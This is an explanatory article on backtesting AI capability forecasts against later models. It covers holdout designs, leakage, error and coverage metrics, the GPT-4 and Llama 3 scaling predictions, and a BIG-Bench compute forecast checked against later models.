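# Backtesting AI capability forecasts against models released later

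## What it means to backtest a capability forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well a future AI model will perform some task. Researchers usually make one by fitting a curve to existing models' scores on a standard test and extending it to future models. To backtest the method, they fit the curve to older or weaker models only and compare its predictions with the scores of newer or stronger ones. The term comes from finance, where analysts test a trading rule on past prices before risking money on it. The results matter to anyone who wants safeguards in place before a model gains a dangerous ability.

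A curve may fit past models well and still fail on the next one, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mainly measures models by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR had fitted an exponential to this measure, with a doubling every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models from the same data. Their curve fit the data much more closely, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) of 27, against 340 for the exponential. It was steepest in June 2025, which had already passed, and this suggested that the time horizon would level off.

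The next model released did not fit the paper's S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper first among forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would flatten, ahead of official projections of solar power and birth rates. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 even landed above METR's earlier exponential trend. However, METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

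Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a rival hypothesis rather than a firm forecast, and they acknowledged that they had measured all their errors in-sample, on the same models they had used for the fit. They had also chosen the S-curve's parameters to minimise the same error they then used to judge it, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that errors on the fitted data don't reliably indicate the size of true forecast errors, so a reliable estimate requires new data.

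### Benchmarks, compute and the sigmoid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats the score as the combined result of the model, the benchmark version, the prompts and tools around the model, the computation allowed per answer, and the judge that marks the answers. Researchers call the work on prompts, tools and extra computation "elicitation". A forecast of "the next model's score" is well defined only once the forecaster has fixed all five factors.

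Forecasters plot scores against release date or against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A common estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word-pieces in the training data. For Meta's Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion word-pieces, this gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Compute reflects a developer's decisions more closely than release date does, but developers often keep it secret. In an audit of 62 systems, Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones.

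Since a percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, a straight line must eventually fail. The usual replacement is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor to a ceiling:

p(x) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

Here p is the score, x is the date or the logarithm of compute, a shifts the curve sideways and b sets its steepness. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the logit transform turns the curve into a straight line:

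logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a sigmoid describes odds that grow by a constant factor with each step in x. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from this link between compute and benchmark error.

A benchmark's floor can be above 0% and its ceiling below 100%. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, probably contains errors in 5 to 10% of its tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them.

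The rest of this section uses an invented example. The best score on a benchmark is 20% in January 2024 and 50% in January 2025, so the odds rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to these two scores, multiplies the odds by four again over the next year, which gives 4:1, or 80%, for January 2026. The best model that month scores 90%. The curve's in-sample error was zero because it had two free parameters and only two points to fit, but its first real forecast was 10 percentage points (pp) too low.

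### Three designs

The least demanding backtest is a holdout by scale, which withholds the largest or strongest models regardless of release date. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted sigmoids to the weaker models and measured the errors on models further along the curve. Ruan and colleagues used the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B for the fit and the 30 with more for the test. This design gives researchers many test cases at once, without waiting for new models. But it mixes release dates, so a small model built with 2024 methods may help fit a curve that is then tested on a large model from 2022. The result shows how more compute affects performance when methods stay within the range of the sample. A forecast of next year's models also has to account for methods outside that range.

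A holdout by time withholds every model released after a cutoff date. The test set therefore reflects what developers invented after that date, including new training methods that change how much a given amount of compute achieves. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted models with downloadable weights into four successive periods up to March 2025, fitted curves on one period and tested them on the next. They scored only later models whose compute lay within the range of the earlier ones. This restriction isolates the effect of time, but it makes the test easier than forecasting a frontier model (one at or near the best performance of its day), which is often both newer and larger than any model used to fit the curves.

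The strictest design is the preregistered forecast, in which the researcher publishes the prediction before the models that will test it exist, so that no one can tune it to their results. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and compared them with 20 further models that they had collected by 1 September. The drawback is the delay, since few new models come out within a few months and a three-year forecast takes three years to check.

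### What leaks into a holdout

A researcher who runs a holdout already knows the withheld scores or could look them up. That knowledge can shape the forecast even when the scores are left out of the fit.

Data preparation can leak information about the test models into a forecast, but this is the easiest kind of leak to prevent. Ruan and colleagues condense the results of several benchmarks into a few measures of general ability, then use those to predict performance on harder tasks. They derived the measures from the fitting set alone before applying them to the test set, because otherwise the stronger models in the test set would have affected how the weaker models were scored.

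The choice of curve is harder to protect from hindsight. Suppose an analyst in February 2026, who knows that the benchmark in the example reached 90%, tries ten curves on the data up to 2025 and reports the one that came closest. If the ten are equally good, miss by 8 pp on average and have independent errors, the best of them will miss by only about 1 pp, through luck alone. Real curves fitted to the same points have correlated errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the forecast look more accurate. Even an analyst who tries only one curve may have picked it because they already knew whether progress had slowed.

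The choice of benchmark can also bring in information from after the cutoff date. A study written in 2026 needs benchmarks with a long and varied record of scores, which excludes tests that models solved within months and tests on which they stayed near zero. A forecaster at the cutoff date could not have known which tests would meet that requirement. The choice of tasks within a benchmark can matter as much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

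A backtest also requires decisions about which releases count as frontier models, which outliers to drop, and how to handle missing data. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so a backtest that needs both has very little data, and its sample depends on what developers disclose.

Such choices can also make the test harder. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that their usual cutoff left too many nearly perfect models in the fitting set, which made the prediction trivial, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its value. They disclosed the change, but they could make it only because they had seen the scores.

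A later cutoff date does not solve all of this. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of pretrained models that forecast time series, calls a temporal holdout "necessary and not sufficient". The holdout guarantees that the model never saw the test observations, but the model may have trained on many series of the same kind. An analyst who has watched scores on a dozen benchmarks rise and level off has similar experience when forecasting the next one.

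Preregistration removes the freedom to choose the curve after the fact, but it leaves some freedom in the scoring, chiefly over which new models count and how to measure them. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) lists fixing criteria in advance among the basic principles of testing. The benchmark may also change. Using seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its task suite, Costa estimates that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. With so few systems the estimate is rough, ranging from just over 2 to about 2.6. But a forecaster who fitted the old version and checked against the new could record a miss even if the trend had continued exactly.

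### Measuring the miss

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring whether each was too high or too low. Misses of 2, 4 and 12 percentage points (pp) give a mean absolute error of 6 pp. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more. It is 7.4 pp for the same three misses. Some papers report the mean squared error without taking the root. If scores run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 is an RMSE of 10 pp. None of these figures shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low, which matters to readers concerned with safety.

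Part of any miss may be noise in the outcome. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%. A forecaster who accounts for uncertainty therefore gives a range, but readers easily confuse two kinds. A confidence interval is a range for the trend line, while a prediction interval is a range for a new model's score and must also allow for the scatter of individual models around the line. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a straight line is fitted to 25 models, then near the middle of the data the 95% confidence interval is about ±2 points and the 95% prediction interval is about ±10 points. More data will shrink the confidence interval towards zero but won't remove the scatter. Even if the line were correct, about two in three new models would score outside the ±2-point confidence interval.

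Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. If six of ten outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, coverage is 60%, and the forecaster looks overconfident. Coverage above 80% suggests excessive caution. Ten cases are weak evidence, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time in the long run, would get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight.

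The idea also works for a one-sided limit. Zhang and colleagues estimate the score below which 98% of models with a given training compute should fall, then subtract 98% from the share of newer models that did. A negative result means more than 2% of the newer models scored above the limit.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because an interval from 0 to 100% contains every score. Pinball loss also penalises needless width. It applies to a quantile, a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability τ. The loss is τ times the gap when the outcome is above the quantile and (1 − τ) times the gap when it is below. If the 90% quantile is a score of 85%, an outcome of 90% gives a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 pp, and an outcome of 80% gives a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 pp. Stating the true quantile minimises the expected loss.

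### Error in score and error in date

A miss can also be measured in time. In the example, the sigmoid doesn't reach 90% until early August 2026, but the actual model reached it in January. The forecast was 10 percentage points too low for January, or about seven months late.

Forecasters often notice a miss in this second form. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, revisits forecasts for 2026 with about ten months of the year left, because the software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

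Errors in months and errors in percentage points do not convert at a fixed rate. A sigmoid's slope is b × p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near the ceiling. On the curve in the example, the rise from 50 to 60% takes three and a half months, the rise from 80 to 90% takes seven, and the rise from 89 to 99% takes almost 22. A forecast that places progress seven months too late misses by 19 pp if it predicted 50%, but by less than 2 pp if it predicted 97%. A small error in the score on a nearly solved benchmark can therefore hide a large error about the pace of progress. The same curve predicts 94% for January 2027, so no model could beat that forecast by more than 6 pp.

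The weakness of errors in date is that they depend on the assumed ceiling. Suppose 5% of the questions are faulty, so the ceiling is really 95%. A sigmoid through the same two points then gives 78% for January 2026, and the error in score grows only from 10 to 12 pp. But this curve does not reach 90% until mid-December, so the error in date grows from seven months to more than eleven.

### What a complete backtest reports

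To judge a backtest, a reader needs six things: the models in the fit, the models in the test, the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looked, in months or in multiples of training compute), a naive baseline, the error and the coverage. Every error figure needs a lead time because errors tend to grow with it, as Epoch AI found for compute. The baseline is a trivial forecast, such as "no change". Armstrong treats comparison with reasonable alternatives as the core of any evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues include a constant that ignores compute.

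| Item | The worked example |
|---|---|
| Fitting set | Best scores of January 2024 (20%) and January 2025 (50%), with an assumed ceiling of 100% |
| Test set | Best score of January 2026 (90%) |
| Lead time | 12 months |
| Naive baselines | No change: 50%, a miss of 40 pp. Same gain as last year: 80%, a miss of 10 pp |
| Error | 10 pp too low, about seven months too late |
| Coverage | Not measurable, since the forecast had no interval |

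The sigmoid easily beats "no change" but only ties with "same gain as last year", because a straight line through 20% and 50% also predicts 80%. This result gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid. The two forecasts differ a year later, when the line reaches an impossible 110% and the sigmoid reaches 94%.

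## How developers predicted GPT-4 and Llama 3 from smaller models

The developer of a large model has better data for forecasting its performance than outsiders do. The developer can train a series of small models with the same methods, fit a curve to their results and extend the curve to the large model before paying for the full training run. OpenAI reported doing this for GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta reported doing it for Llama 3 in 2024. Both cases are holdouts by scale, with a lead time measured in compute. Neither was strictly a preregistered forecast, because each company published its prediction together with the outcome.

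### GPT-4

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes a forecast of the model's final loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. OpenAI fitted this curve:

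L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from the run. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate but gave no numerical error.

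OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass these checks. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems fell roughly as a power of compute. This steady decline can produce a steep rise in the pass rate. In a hypothetical example, a model's typical pass rate is 1%, so −ln(pass rate) is 4.6, and this value falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. The pass rate then rises to 12% with 10 times the compute, 37% with 100 times and 63% with 1,000 times.

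This method needs pass rates above zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where a forecast from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute was very close to GPT-4's actual result. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Requiring every model to have solved each problem matters for safety, because it means this method cannot forecast an ability that small models never show.

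The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question describes a bet, its odds and its result, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In the worked examples shown to the model, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the test question the odds and the result disagree, so a model that has learned to judge by the result answers incorrectly. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, and extending that trend would have led to a prediction of a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

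### Llama 3

Meta wanted to forecast a benchmark score for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), existing formulas typically predicted only next-token loss and were noisy because they were based on small training runs. Meta therefore predicted the score in two steps, which it illustrated with ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

Meta began by training models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. At each compute budget, it tried several model sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best use of that budget. It then fitted a straight line relating the compute of these best models to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC Challenge. This negative log-likelihood is the same −ln(p) as in the loss, but applied to the right answer to each exam question.

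In the other step, Meta converted likelihood into accuracy by fitting a sigmoid to the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. With both fits, it could predict a likelihood from a planned amount of compute, and then a score from that likelihood.

The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and wrote that it "only slightly underestimates" the final result. In describing the method, Meta gave neither the error in percentage points nor an interval.

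The 3,800-fold gap applies only to the step from compute to likelihood. The gap was much smaller for the step from likelihood to accuracy, because the sigmoid used data from Llama 2 models, and Llama 3 used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest of these. Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on different data and split text into tokens differently, so the forecast relied on the link between likelihood and accuracy being similar for both generations, as it apparently was on this benchmark.

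Meta also used the small runs to design the large one. Their results suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. Meta therefore tested its forecast on a model close to the design it had derived from the same experiments. A model further from that design would have been a harder test.

### Why loss is easier to predict than a task score

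Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and it reflects every small improvement in the model's probabilities. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong answer 40%. A larger model gives them 30% and 36%, and a still larger one gives them 40% and 30%. The loss on the right answer, −ln(p), falls from 1.61 to 1.20 to 0.92, while the accuracy score is zero for the first two models and one for the third.

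To predict a model's multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, as well as the probability of the right one. A model that assigns a 30% probability to the right answer gets the question right if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 50%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on the wrong choices as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

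Small models' scores can also carry almost no information. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, built the Delphi series of models to test such forecasts. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Marin therefore fits its curves to the probabilities and converts them to scores with a sigmoid, much as Meta did.

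Even within a single training run, the choice of what to extrapolate can greatly affect a forecast's accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a test that used early checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) to predict ARC Challenge accuracy after about 18 times as much compute. The root-mean-square error ranged from 2.2 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the predictor. The model's training data and methods stayed the same, so a change of developer cannot explain the larger errors.

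Averaging scores over several tasks removes some of the noise. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) forecast the scores of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters from the records of smaller ones, using TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts from tables of past examples. TabPFN's mean absolute error on the average of ten benchmarks was 1.6 percentage points, against 3.4 for a standard machine-learning method given the same records. It still underestimated the strongest of the larger models.

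### How accurate loss forecasts were in 2026

Research from 2026 supplies the error figures that OpenAI left out. Most of it starts from the Chinchilla law, a formula named after a 2022 DeepMind model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. The formula adds the benefits of a bigger model and of more data as separate terms.

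Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argued that the two benefits interact. They raised the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power k, which they estimated from the data, and compared the formulas on a public collection of about 400 training runs. They grouped the runs by the ratio of tokens to parameters, withheld the eight that used the most compute in each of 14 groups, and fitted each formula to the rest. Their formula had about a quarter of the Chinchilla law's error. However, they had studied the same collection when designing the formula, so the result may overstate its accuracy. The two formulas did about equally well on the original Chinchilla measurements.

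*ArchSpace* (2026) offers a cleaner test because its researchers froze the fitted formula before training larger models to check it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reused the Chinchilla data, fitting 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and testing the fit on larger ones. Marin preregistered its forecast for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train.

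| Source | Models withheld | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | One run with 300 times the compute of the fit | Within 0.2% |
| *ArchSpace* | Runs with larger compute budgets | 0.32% on average, at most 0.5% |
| Videau and colleagues | The 112 most expensive runs | 0.60% on average with the new formula, 2.34% with the Chinchilla law |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 23 models with more than 4 billion parameters | 0.79% or 1.34% on average, depending on the formula |

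These percentage errors are more significant than they look, because loss changes slowly as compute grows. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.20, of which 1.70 is the floor, and ten times the compute removes 30% of the remaining 0.50, so the loss falls to 2.05. A forecast of "no change" would miss by only 7%. A forecast that is 1% too high would describe a model trained with about 30% less compute than the real one. A developer planning a budget may be able to tolerate that, but predicting loss to within 1% is less impressive than predicting a benchmark score to within 1%.

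The Chinchilla law's errors also grew sharply outside the range of the fit. On a second set of runs, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, it missed by 0.8% on withheld models inside that range and by 5.2% on three runs with about ten times the compute of any other run in the set. When the researchers fitted it only to the lower-compute runs at the edges of the range, its error on those three rose to 14.6%. Their own formula missed by 0.7% and 1.2% in the same two tests.

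The floor is another source of error, particularly when the loss covers one narrow task. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* includes forecasts for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor was off by about 22% on larger models. Adding a floor cut the error to 5.9% for one family of models and 10.2% for another. Without a floor, the predicted loss keeps falling towards zero, so the forecast overestimated how well the larger models would do.

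Few of these forecasts came with an interval. An exception is Li and Liu's forecast of the loss of a 535-billion-parameter model that Marin was training in public. They froze the forecast on 25 August 2026, after 3.84% of the run. Over the next 14 checkpoints, its mean absolute error in loss was 0.022, against 0.058 for Marin's official forecast, and its 90% intervals contained the actual loss every time. That is weak evidence of calibration, because forecast errors at checkpoints from the same run tend to be in the same direction.

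The comparison also gave Li and Liu's method an advantage, because it used five early results from the run. Without them, its error was 0.079, worse than the official forecast's. Li and Liu scored the forecast only up to 14.6% of training, so they did not test its prediction of the final loss.

### When loss extrapolation fails

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) shows how a smooth curve can mislead over a much shorter lead time than OpenAI's. Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared two training recipes. One added several changes that had helped small models, including a different way of scaling the updates during training. For each recipe, Xiao fitted a power law with a floor, the form OpenAI had used, to five models trained with up to 40 exaFLOP (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP).

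The modified recipe's loss diverged from its predicted trend at around 300 exaFLOP, less than ten times the compute of the fit. The other recipe's loss diverged at around 1,000 exaFLOP, less than 30 times the compute of the fit. Both curves still captured the general decline in loss, but they were too imprecise to show which recipe was better. They predicted that the modified recipe would lose its lead between 4,000 and 5,000 exaFLOP, but it did so between 200 and 300. A developer who trusted the forecast would have chosen the worse recipe for any run between roughly 300 and 4,000 exaFLOP.

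Xiao could not explain this reversal but traced others to settings that work well for small models and harm large ones. In one experiment, a fixed learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model) worked as well as one that shrank with model size up to a certain width, then fell steadily further behind. Both rules produced nearly the same loss in small models, so those results did not reveal the later gap. Xiao cited GPT-4 as evidence that accurate extrapolation over 1,000 or even 10,000 times the compute is possible, but added that the techniques and conditions behind it remained unclear.

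Careful tuning may prevent some of these failures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) revisits a survey that found scaling laws built from small models unreliable. It finds that, with rigorous tuning, even models with a few million parameters scale regularly, though it still advises care in extrapolating.

Tuning cannot supply information that the small runs never contained, however. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined fits in which every model had the same ratio r of tokens to parameters. Since D = rN in such a fit, and the exponents α and β are often nearly equal, the two shrinking terms of the Chinchilla law merge:

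A/N^α + B/(rN)^α = (A + B/r^α)/N^α

The data determine the combined numerator but not A and B separately. Very different pairs of values therefore fit equally well and give the same prediction for a larger model with the same ratio. Their predictions differ for a model with a different ratio, such as a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text. A developer with an excellent forecasting record at one ratio could still have little basis for a forecast at another.

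### How far the two cases can be trusted

GPT-4 and Llama 3 each provide only one large model for testing the developer's forecasting method. A single success shows that an accurate forecast is possible, but not how often the method would miss or by how much. GPT-4's results on six groups of coding problems add some information, but anything unusual about the model's training could have affected all six. Neither company published an uncertainty interval for the forecasts described here, so readers can't check how often results fell within the expected range.

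The developers also chose which forecasts to show. OpenAI published a chart for one of six groups of coding problems, and Meta illustrated its method with one benchmark. Both may have had good reasons, and OpenAI disclosed that its forecast for the easiest group was off. But readers cannot tell how many other tasks the companies tried to predict, or whether the published forecasts were typical.

Both companies kept the training recipe largely fixed between the small models and the large one. This made their forecasts more accurate but, like any backtest that holds out models by scale, left the effect of new methods untested. Outsiders usually have to combine models from many developers, and those models' scores on individual tasks scatter more widely. Meta's formula starts from the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It has no term for later training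 in reasoning or tool use, or for extra computation when the model answers. A safety team would need to forecast those effects separately.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped others would do the same. Marin's 2026 model card for Delphi shows that a developer can publish this kind of record. It reports a preregistered numerical forecast of loss and the forecast's error. It also describes forecasts for HumanEval and two other benchmarks, without giving their errors. Delphi is a research project with models far smaller than Llama 3's largest, so its card doesn't show that frontier developers publish such forecasts in their own system cards.

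## Training compute as a predictor of BIG-Bench and MMLU scores

In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, David Owen tested forecasts based on pooled results from many developers' published models. He used BIG-Bench and MMLU scores from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute. BIG-Bench has more than 200 language tasks contributed by researchers, on subjects from arithmetic to proverbs. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

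### How the backtest worked

Raw compute is a poor scale for comparing such a mixed group of models. Two models trained with the same compute can end with different losses if one is too large for its training data. Owen therefore used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and data. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the constants DeepMind published for the Chinchilla law, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens would reach the same loss with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-3's scaled compute is about a third of its actual compute.

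Owen then fitted a sigmoid relating score to scaled compute on lower-compute models and tested it on held-out models with more compute. For aggregate scores, which average over many tasks, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. The error grew gradually with larger increases.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly those scored by multiple choice. Averaging hides much of this error because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. If forecasts for 23 tasks each typically missed by 15 pp and the misses were independent, the forecast of the average score would typically miss by only about 3 pp. The forecast for any one dangerous skill would still typically miss by 15 pp.

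The 10% figure also needs caution, since a forecast can have a small error simply because the score barely changed, as on a task where every model guesses. Owen's single-task forecasts did beat both chance and each task's average score. But when scores on a task are rising, an average of past scores is easy to beat, and assuming the same gain as last time would have been a harder baseline.

### Why weak models are a poor guide to the steep rise

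Owen concluded that a forecast needs some existing progress on the benchmark. This is because the lower end of the sigmoid is almost flat. In the invented example below, two curves describe a test with four options per question, so both start from a floor of 25%. Curve A is twice as steep as curve B and reaches its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP, while B reaches its own at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B |
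|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 10²² | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10²³ | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 62.5% | 30.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 94.3% | 41.7% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 25% by up to about 2.7 percentage points either way in 95% of cases. The two curves almost coincide for models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, so we can't tell from those models' scores which curve is right, although the curves differ by 32 percentage points at 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding more models from the lower range helps very little.

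*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to whether and when performance rose above chance. Some tasks first did so with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters. Others stayed at chance until PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion. No model beat random guessing on some tasks, including 8 of the 13 that involved visual reasoning. An analyst who withheld PaLM's results would have had only chance-level scores from which to predict its performance on the tasks where it was the first to beat chance.

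### The forecast that BIG-Bench would reach 80%

Owen also extrapolated beyond his data, forecasting that if trends continued, BIG-Bench performance could pass 80%, which he treated as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. He put the chance of reaching 80% by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about 90%.

Later developers mostly reported scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 BIG-Bench tasks, so the check has to use those scores. The table combines results from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, Google's *Gemini* (2023) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's later list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which also includes figures for some smaller models. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, both given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits*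 (2025).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 83.6% | 83.7% |

On this evidence, the 90% statement was right, but the central estimate of the compute needed was too high. GPT-4 passed 80% with about a third of the predicted compute, and DeepSeek-V3 with about an eighteenth. Converting to scaled compute would not reduce the error, because a model's scaled compute cannot exceed its actual compute.

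In percentage points, the miss was compatible with the backtest's usual error of 6 points. Llama 3.1 scored 82.9% with less compute than the forecast required for 80%, so its score was more than 2.9 points above the prediction. But the gap in time was large. Gemini Ultra came close to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, but the first models on Epoch AI's list with estimates above that level, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

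GPT-4 is a doubtful test case, however, because it came out three months before Owen's study, although OpenAI had disclosed neither its compute nor a BIG-Bench score. OpenAI left BIG-Bench out of its results because it had found parts of the benchmark in GPT-4's training data. The 83.1% score comes from Google's own test of GPT-4. Gemini Ultra is also a weak test case. Epoch AI estimated its compute partly from its benchmark scores, so using it to test a link between compute and scores is circular. Llama 3.1 is a better test case because Meta released it a year after the forecast and its compute can be calculated from its published size and amount of training data.

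The change of benchmark could bias the comparison in either direction. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how the creators of BIG-Bench Hard chose its tasks. They removed tasks that lacked a human baseline or had too few examples, among others, and then removed every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater. This last step should make 80% harder to reach. But the filters also removed many unusual tasks, which could make 80% easier to reach, since early models made no progress on some tasks in the full collection.

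Prompting probably favoured the later models. GPT-3 and PaLM could not beat the average human on BIG-Bench Hard when asked for a direct answer. Google's comparison used chain-of-thought prompts, which lead a model to write out its reasoning before answering. A curve fitted to direct-answer scores would underestimate the score of a model tested this way, even if the curve predicted the model's underlying ability perfectly.

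Scaled compute corrects for a poor balance of parameters and data, but it has a more basic limit in that it does not account for cleaner data or a better design. Llama 3.1 used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored lower on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's developers attributed its gains over DeepSeek-V2 to better architecture and data as well as greater scale. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by replacing compute with a general capability score.

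Epoch AI has since measured how loosely training compute and benchmark scores are linked by estimating compute from scores. Its researchers wanted estimates for models whose developers kept their compute secret, so they fitted sigmoids for several benchmarks, using only relatively efficient models, and read off the compute that matched each model's scores. When they withheld models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

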